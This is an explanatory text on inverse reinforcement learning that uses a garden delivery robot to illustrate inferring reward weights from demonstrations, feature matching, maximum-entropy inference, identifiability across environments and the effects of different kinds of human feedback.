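A designer who finds it hard to write down weights can steer the robot herself for a few deliveries and have a program find weights that explain her routes. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, the program is given the environment and the features, and searches for weights under which the behaviour of an expert, here the designer, is optimal or close to it.

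### Choices as inequalities

Suppose the expert takes route a when route b is also available. If she always takes the best route, her weights satisfy

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0

The weights are −1 for a step and −g for a grass cell. In her own garden, the designer steers the robot along the 8-step path, which implies −4 + 2g ≥ 0, so g is at least 2. In her neighbour's, she steers it across the lawn instead of along the 12-step path, which implies 8 − 2g ≥ 0, so g is at most 4. She found the same bounds earlier by asking herself what the robot should do, but here the program calculates them from her driving.

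The weights consistent with the observed behaviour are those that satisfy every inequality so far, here any g from 2 to 4. A hundred more deliveries in her own garden would not narrow this range, because each one repeats the inequality g ≥ 2. A delivery in a garden with a 10-step path would halve it.

In a random environment, the program compares actions instead of routes. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues start from the condition that a policy π is optimal if

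w · (ψ(s, π(s)) − ψ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s and action b, where ψ is the policy's successor features. A garden with 30 cells and four actions gives 90 such inequalities, but only if the program knows what the expert would do in every cell. A recorded route covers only the cells along it.

Even weights of zero satisfy all these inequalities, as noted in course slides from the University of Toronto, so the program needs a rule for choosing among the consistent weights. One common rule picks the weights that give the observed behaviour the largest lead over its alternatives. With the step weight fixed at −1, the path leads by 2g − 4 in the designer's garden and the lawn leads by 8 − 2g in the neighbour's, so the smaller of the two leads is largest at g = 3. This value is a sensible guess, but it comes from the rule, since the observed routes fit g = 2.1 and g = 3.9 just as well.

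### Feature matching

A robot that only has to do well in the garden where it watched the expert doesn't need the right weights. It can match the expert's feature expectation, because two policies with the same feature expectation have equal value whatever the weights are.

Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm, which Zahavy and colleagues present in the following steps:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectation μ_E from demonstrations. Choose any starting policy and call its feature expectation μ̄.
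2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. They reward the features that the expert has more of and penalise those she has less of.
3. Find the best policy for these weights and compute its feature expectation μ_new.
4. Move μ̄ towards μ_new, stopping at the point on the line between them that is closest to μ_E. The fraction of the way to move is α = (μ_new − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².
5. Repeat from step 2 until μ̄ is close enough to μ_E.

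The result is a mixture of the policies found along the way, from which the robot draws one at the start of each run.

Suppose the only routes are the short one across the lawn and the 8-step path, and the designer takes the path on three deliveries out of four. Her average feature totals are (7, 0.5, 1). If the program starts with the short route, at (4, 2, 1), its weights are (3, −1.5, 0). Under these weights the path scores 24 and the short route 9, so the new policy is to take the path. The fraction α is 15/20, or 0.75, so the robot takes the path on 75% of its deliveries. Its average totals then equal the designer's, so their average scores are equal under any weights. Under the weights −1, −3 and 20, for example, both average 11.5 points.

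The program's weights, however, give the robot 3 points for every step. They are not the designer's, and Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the expert's reward. With these weights, the robot takes the 12-step path in the neighbour's garden, whereas a designer with a grass penalty below 4 would want it to cross the lawn. Copying the expert's totals doesn't work there either, because no mixture of the neighbour's two routes averages 7 steps and half a grass cell.

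Each round requires solving a planning problem, so the number of rounds matters. Abbeel and Ng's bound on this number grows slightly faster than k/((1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features and ε is the permitted distance from the expert's feature expectation, so halving ε roughly quadruples the bound. Zahavy and colleagues recognised the algorithm as a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way of minimising a function over a convex set, and added steps that remove weight from policies that proved unhelpful. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/ε), so each halving of ε adds about the same number of rounds.

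Feature matching also copies the expert's mistakes. If she takes the middle route of 7 steps and 1 grass cell, the robot learns to average 7 steps and 1 grass cell. Zahavy and colleagues describe an alternative by Syed and Schapire (2008), which treats the problem as a game between a player who chooses weights and one who chooses policies. If the program is told that steps and grass are both bad, this game can produce a better policy than the expert's. Taking the path on two thirds of deliveries and the lawn on the rest averages 6.67 steps and 0.67 grass cells, less of both than the middle route.

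### Maximum-entropy inference

To use the weights in another garden, the program needs an estimate of the weights themselves. The expert's occasional departures from her usual route can help, if the program assumes that she follows the softened choice rule, under which P(ξ) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ)). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach. The program looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If nothing in the environment is random, the average log-probability of a demonstration is

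L(w) = w · Φ_E − log Σ exp(w · Φ(ξ))

where Φ_E is the average of the expert's feature totals and the sum runs over all trajectories. The derivative of the logarithm is the average of Φ under the model's own probabilities, so the gradient of L is

∇L(w) = expert's feature totals − model's expected feature totals

If the expert enters less grass than the model predicts, the program lowers the grass weight. It then recomputes the model's totals and repeats. When the gradient reaches zero, the model's feature totals match the expert's, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Unlike that method, this one also produces weights that explain how often the expert takes each route.

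The designer who follows the path on 75% of deliveries averages 0.5 grass cells per delivery. With her step weight fixed at −1 and g = 2, the model predicts that she takes each route half the time and averages 1 grass cell. The gradient for the grass weight is therefore 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Changing the weight by the full gradient raises g to 2.5. The model then predicts 0.54 grass cells, so the next change is only 0.04. Further updates bring g to about 2.55.

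The estimate of 2.55 is much more precise than the inequality g ≥ 2, but the extra precision depends on the softened rule. If the designer crosses the lawn on a quarter of her deliveries because she is in a hurry on those days, 2.55 doesn't measure how much she minds grass. If she takes the path every time, no finite value of g fits best, because a higher g always makes her behaviour slightly more probable. Programs therefore limit the size of the weights or penalise large ones.

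For a robot arm, the sum over all trajectories is also impossible to compute, so programs sum over a sample instead. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, generate this sample with a planner. Their program starts with one demonstration and small weights, plans a trajectory using those weights, and compares it with the demonstration. It then adjusts the weights to make the demonstration more probable, plans again, and keeps the adjustment only if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost. Early plans go straight through obstacles, and the program learns from them to give obstacles more weight.

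In a simulation with a seven-joint arm, four obstacles and 37 weights, the method needed 14 sampled trajectories, while two earlier methods needed 20 and 55. "Minimal observations" refers to these samples. All the methods also learned from a demonstration, which the researchers generated with a planner and known weights.

Under those known weights, the learned behaviour's cost was about 14% more than the lowest possible in the original task, but twice as much after the researchers moved the obstacles and the goal. This counts less against the learned weights than it may seem to, because the researchers had tuned the known weights for the first arrangement. In the new one, the known weights made the arm hit the obstacles, while the learned weights did not. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest their method finds smaller, better balanced weights, but say this needs further investigation.

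### What one environment cannot reveal

The designer's driving in her own garden gives no information about the flower weight or the arrival weight, because neither feature differs between the routes. When she avoids a place, her choice gives only a lower limit on the size of its penalty, since she would drive around lava whether it was worth −100 or −1,000.

Larian and colleagues give a general version of this limit. If a second environment allows a difference in feature totals between trajectories that no combination of the differences possible in the first can produce, some weights fit all possible feedback in the first environment but not in the second. They also compared two small grids with the same two features and found that one left a strictly larger set of consistent weights than the other. A reward learned in this less informative grid could therefore fail in the other, whereas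 a reward learned in the more informative grid would work in both.

Even for features that do vary, some changes to the reward leave no trace in behaviour. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number h(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s') = γh(s') − h(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over a whole trajectory, each potential that the robot gains by entering a state cancels when it leaves. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, all that remains is −h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

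A change of this kind to the delivery robot's weights can go undetected. Suppose an observer adds 1 to the step penalty and 2 to the grass penalty. Crossing the designer's lawn then loses another 4 + 4 = 8 points, and the 8-step path also loses another 8. If these are the only two routes, nothing she does in this garden can distinguish the two sets of weights, even if she follows the softened rule, however long the program watches. In the neighbour's garden, the lawn again loses 8 more points but the path loses 12, so the change favours the lawn by 4 points.

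With a separate reward for every state and action, the freedom is much greater. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), which describes all the rewards that explain a softened policy. Leaving out their dependence on time, these are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where v can be any function of the state. A program that knows the policy exactly in a garden of 30 cells can therefore still choose 30 numbers freely.

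The scale of the weights is also ambiguous, even if the expert follows the softened rule. Larger weights have the same effect on her behaviour as a lower temperature, so the program has to assume one to estimate the other. Hao and colleagues set the temperature in the original environment to 1, which makes that temperature the unit of reward.

They also have to choose one of the many rewards that explain the behaviour, which they do by fixing the average one-step reward in each state under a chosen policy. For example, the designer might assume that waiting earns zero reward in every state. This gives a unique answer, but it relies on an assumption the program has not learned, and a wrong choice can produce wrong behaviour in the new environment.

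Sampling errors cause a separate problem. The simple procedure estimates the reward first and then plans in the new environment as if the estimate were exact, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which removes the largest part of one such error, but the choice of reward is still an assumption.

### Why two environments can be enough

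Suppose the designer follows the softened rule, and the program has to infer her step penalty c and her grass penalty g from her choices. In her own garden, the path's lead over the lawn is 2g − 4c. She takes the path on 75% of deliveries, so this lead must be log 3, or about 1.10. Infinitely many pairs of penalties satisfy that equation. In her neighbour's garden, the lead is 2g − 8c. If she takes the 12-step path there on 5% of deliveries, the lead is about −2.94. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4c ≈ 4.04, so c is about 1 and g about 2.6.

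The second garden has to change the formula for the lead. If it only added two steps to both routes, the lead would still be 2g − 4c and the program would have the same equation twice.

Changing the transition probabilities on a single map can also help distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour. Suppose an observer changes the reward by adding 5 points for driving onto the first grass cell and subtracting 5 for trying to drive off it. These changes cancel on the dry lawn. On the wet lawn, each attempt to leave fails with probability 0.2, so the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average. Each crossing then loses an average of 1.25 points, which makes the expert less likely to cross than she would be without the changes to the reward. If the observer subtracted the 5 points only when the robot left the cell, the changes would cancel on the wet lawn too. The proofs that follow therefore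 concern rewards for states and actions, not for whole transitions.

According to Villin and colleagues, work by Cao and colleagues, by Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) and by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) shows that as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues recover the reward up to a constant, but assume that the expert's policy is known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study demonstrations instead and give conditions under which the learned reward works in other environments. Whether it does depends on how far the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in one environment also leave it unchanged in the other.

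All three results assume a softened expert and ergodicity, which roughly means that the expert keeps returning to every part of the environment. A robot that stops at the door doesn't satisfy ergodicity unless a new delivery begins. The unknown constant also matters for the delivery robot, because its episodes vary in length.

For an expert who always takes the best route, two environments usually leave a range of weights, however often she repeats her choices.

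### Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops

A designer can also express her preferences without driving the robot. Larian and colleagues compare four kinds of feedback, all of which give inequalities of the same form if the person never makes a mistake. A demonstration ranks one route above every alternative from the same start, and a comparison ranks one of two given routes above the other. A correction ranks a new route above the one the robot took from the same start, and an emergency stop ranks standing still above continuing.

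With five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest set of consistent weights, because each demonstration implies many inequalities and each piece of any other type of feedback implies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Demonstrations do not rank the inferior routes. However often the designer drives along her 8-step path, her demonstrations don't show whether she would rather take the 11-step detour or cross the lawn. A single comparison between those two routes would show which she prefers.

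The researchers then studied how a teacher who knows the true weights could convey them with little feedback. Their program lists every distinct inequality that feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It picks the environment that contributes the most inequalities, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new ones until the list is covered. It selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

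They tried this on 50 six-by-six grids and 50 maps with lava, holding out ten of each for testing. For comparison, another teacher spread the same amount of feedback evenly at random. The table gives the average number of environments each teacher used.

| Feedback | Grids, selected | Grids, random | Lava maps, selected | Lava maps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
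| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The selected feedback led to zero regret in the new grids and almost none on the new lava maps, while random feedback left considerable regret. Both methods used fairly similar numbers of environments, so the advantage must come mostly from which environments and feedback the program selected. The selected feedback covered every inequality on the list, while random feedback covered only a small fraction.

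The value of each kind of feedback also depended on the map. With random feedback, stops did better than comparisons on the lava maps. People stop a robot just before it enters lava, so each stop gives information about the largest penalty, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

These results describe an ideal teacher. A real designer could make the same selection only if she already knew the weights she was trying to communicate and answered without errors.

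### Choosing where the expert should demonstrate

When the weights are unknown, a program has to choose environments using its current uncertainty about them. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate why this matters with a maze that contains lava and three goals. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the nearest goal, so the program can't infer the other two from the expert's behaviour. Their program adds obstacles so that the expert goes elsewhere. In an example with three successive mazes, it located the goals and the lava.

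The program keeps a set of plausible rewards and looks for the maze where not knowing the true one would lose the most reward. For each maze, it finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the plausible rewards, then selects the maze where this lowest average is highest. If every g from 2 to 4 is equally likely, a garden with an 8-step or a 12-step path has an average regret of zero, because one route is best throughout the range. With a 10-step path, the average regret is 0.5. A garden with 20 grass cells on the lawn and a path 60 steps longer also has its switching point at g = 3, but its average regret is 5. The program would choose this larger garden, although the designer's choice of route would give the same information about g in the garden with the 10-step path.

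Villin and colleagues measure how informative demonstrations in an environment are by how strongly the softened expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in each combination of weights. For the grass weight in a garden with two routes, this measure is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of deliveries on which the expert takes the path. Demonstrations are therefore most informative where the expert has difficulty choosing. The measure is 1 when she takes each route equally often, 0.75 when she takes the path on 75% of deliveries, and 0.19 when she takes it on 95%.

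During a warm-up, the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn. After each round, the program estimates the weights and adds up its information about every combination of weights. Once the estimate is good enough, it selects the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has. After many demonstrations in the designer's own garden, it would still have no information about the combination "1 more per step and 2 more per grass cell", so it would select the neighbour's garden.

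Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the largest regret across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. The number of environments affects how long the warm-up takes, but not this rate. For an environment outside the collection, the bound has an extra term for combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce that term, so the designer has to add a different environment.

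In tests with 100 random mazes, a version of the program without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the regret that a program visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. The proof requires a warm-up, and the version with one caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The required length of the warm-up depends on the unknown weights, so the researchers used a third of the available demonstrations for it.

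The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells she could reach were worth the same. Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis's rule would tend to avoid such mazes, because their regret is close to zero. On the mixed training sets described earlier, the largest loss in new environments, again multiplied by 100, was 12.6 without a warm-up and 13.6 with one. A 2024 version of Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis's method had a loss of 16.5.

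### When the program doesn't know the features

These methods assume that the program already has the right features. If one is missing, the program attributes its effect to the features it has. For example, if the designer crosses the lawn to avoid passing the bedroom window, a program with no feature for the window infers that she hardly minds grass and would then send the robot across her own lawn.

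Shehab and colleagues try to find the features as well as the weights. They study an expert whose weights change over time while the features stay the same, such as an agent that sometimes wants to go home and sometimes wants to drink water. They put the rewards for each moment in a separate column of a table. If two features explain all the rewards, every column is a weighted sum of the same two lists of numbers, so the table has a rank of 2. They look for the lowest-rank table that explains the expert's policy, using an approximation that is faster to compute.

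In a five-by-five grid, the program recovered two features that matched the home and water cells. The researchers then added walls or sticky cells to the grid. In these changed grids, the policies that the program computed from its learned reward predicted the expert's behaviour better than policies from two earlier methods, and almost as well as policies computed from the true reward.

The program had the expert's exact policy in these transfer tests. In another experiment, on detecting when a reward changed, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five changes reliably, and found about one with 200,000. The features are also not unique, because any two independent mixtures of "home" and "water" explain the behaviour equally well. Shehab and colleagues used the true features to align their results for comparison, which a designer who doesn't know the features could not do.

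### When the expert isn't optimal

If the program treats every choice as optimal, one careless delivery can rule out the true weights. The softened rule allows for mistakes, but the program still needs an accurate estimate of how common they are. Suppose the designer's grass penalty is 3 and she is twice as consistent as the program assumes. She takes the 8-step path on 98% of deliveries instead of 88%. With the step weight fixed at −1, the program infers a grass penalty of 4. In a garden with an 11-step path, the robot then stays off the grass, although crossing would lose only 10 points under her true weights.

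Villin and colleagues prove that their results still hold for an imperfect expert, with an added error proportional to how suboptimal she is. The proof also applies when the assumed temperature is wrong. But their experiments used a simulated expert who followed the softened rule exactly, so they do not show how large this error would be for a person.

### When the program misjudges the expert's options

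Each inequality also depends on what the expert could have done instead. Suppose someone has opened the gate that gives a 5-step route with no grass. The program's map includes the gate, but the designer doesn't know about it and takes the 8-step path as usual. The program infers that she prefers 8 steps without grass to 5 steps without grass, which is possible only if she likes extra steps or doesn't mind them. With the step weight fixed at −1, no value of g is consistent with her choice. Maximum-entropy inference would keep raising g rather than report a contradiction, because making the lawn less likely is the only way left to make the 8-step path more probable.

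The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a fence blocks the path on the day of the demonstration, but the program has no record of it. When she crosses the lawn, the program infers that g is at most 2. This penalty is plausible, and nothing in the calculation indicates an error. The robot will then cross the lawn even after the fence is removed.

Emergency stops can mislead the program in the same way. In Larian and colleagues' model, the alternative to continuing is to stay in place for the rest of the episode. Suppose waiting counts as taking steps, and the designer stops the robot after its first step, just before it enters the grass. Standing still scores −4, while continuing would have scored 20 − 4 − 2g, so the program infers that g is at least 10. If she stopped the robot because she wanted it to take the path, she meant only that g is above 2. With a penalty of 10 or more,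 the robot would not cross her neighbour's lawn, and it would take a path of up to 24 steps to avoid two cells of grass.
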